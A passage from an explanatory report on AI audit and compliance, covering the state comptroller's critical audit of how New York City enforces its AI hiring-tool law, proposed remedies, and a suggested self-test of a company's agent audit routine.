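Checking AI output may help organisations avoid fines. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, reports that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that check it. The skipped checks may not cause the fines, because a badly run department would probably skip checks and also break rules unrelated to AI.

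### How the city enforced its law

The 9% in the lawyer's calculation assumes that someone is checking for compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, but applicants who never learn that software screened their applications have no reason to complain.

The state comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

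The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because three-quarters of the test calls failed to reach the office. The department attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources, which may be part of the reason. But it had a formal workbook for such reviews and did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have. Lack of ownership was also a problem, since most complaints about hiring tools never reached anyone responsible for handling them.

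The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, get technical help and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints. The Cornell researchers had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller disagrees, and the department defended itself by citing resources rather than a lack of legal power.

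DLA Piper advises employers and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells them audits, so both gain if employers expect a crackdown. Even so, a crackdown may be coming. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. If that effort reaches hiring tools, researchers could test the incentive explanation by repeating the 2024 count to see whether more employers post audits and whether more of the posted ratios are below 0.8. If only good audits increased, that would suggest employers were still choosing what to show.

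The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain why. That would turn most cases of null compliance into either compliance or a statement that someone could check. A central register would make audits easier to find. Lawmakers could also limit how far others may use a voluntarily published audit against the employer, much as Texas's AI law rewards companies that discover their own violations. Employers might then publish more bad results, but applicants harmed by those results would be in a weaker position, so the protection should probably depend on the employer fixing the problem.

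Self-reporting is also a weakness in the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city still relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the technology office answered that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

### Finding out which obstacle a company has

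None of the three explanations fits every case. Lack of means is most convincing where a platform does not provide the evidence, as with some staff-built agents. It explains much less in New York, where employers paid for audits and then kept them private. The incentives explanation has the best data, but they come from one city's law on hiring tools, not agents. The ownership explanation is plausible but has the least evidence, partly because findings that nobody acts on rarely leave records that researchers could count.

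There is even less evidence that any remedy works. Governance-as-Code saved time on one chatbot audit, which supports the case for better tools. The Cook County assessor's office repaired its list of inputs, which shows that a team can close a known gap when someone takes charge of it. Each of these is a single case. In New York, a legal duty with weak enforcement has produced some audits, but the experience there does not yet show what strong enforcement would do.

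A company can test its own audit routine without waiting for better research. The purchasing company could place one realistic split order among its run records, tell only the board and the accountants, and track what happens. If the record lacks the fields to show the split, or the judge misses it, the company needs better logs or a better check. If the judge flags the order but nobody reads the flag for a week, the company needs to make someone responsible for acting on flags by a set deadline. If a reviewer confirms the split and the head of purchasing then asks for it to be relabelled as two separate requests, the problem is incentives, which new software won't fix. The board could start by judging the head of purchasing on more than the agent's savings.
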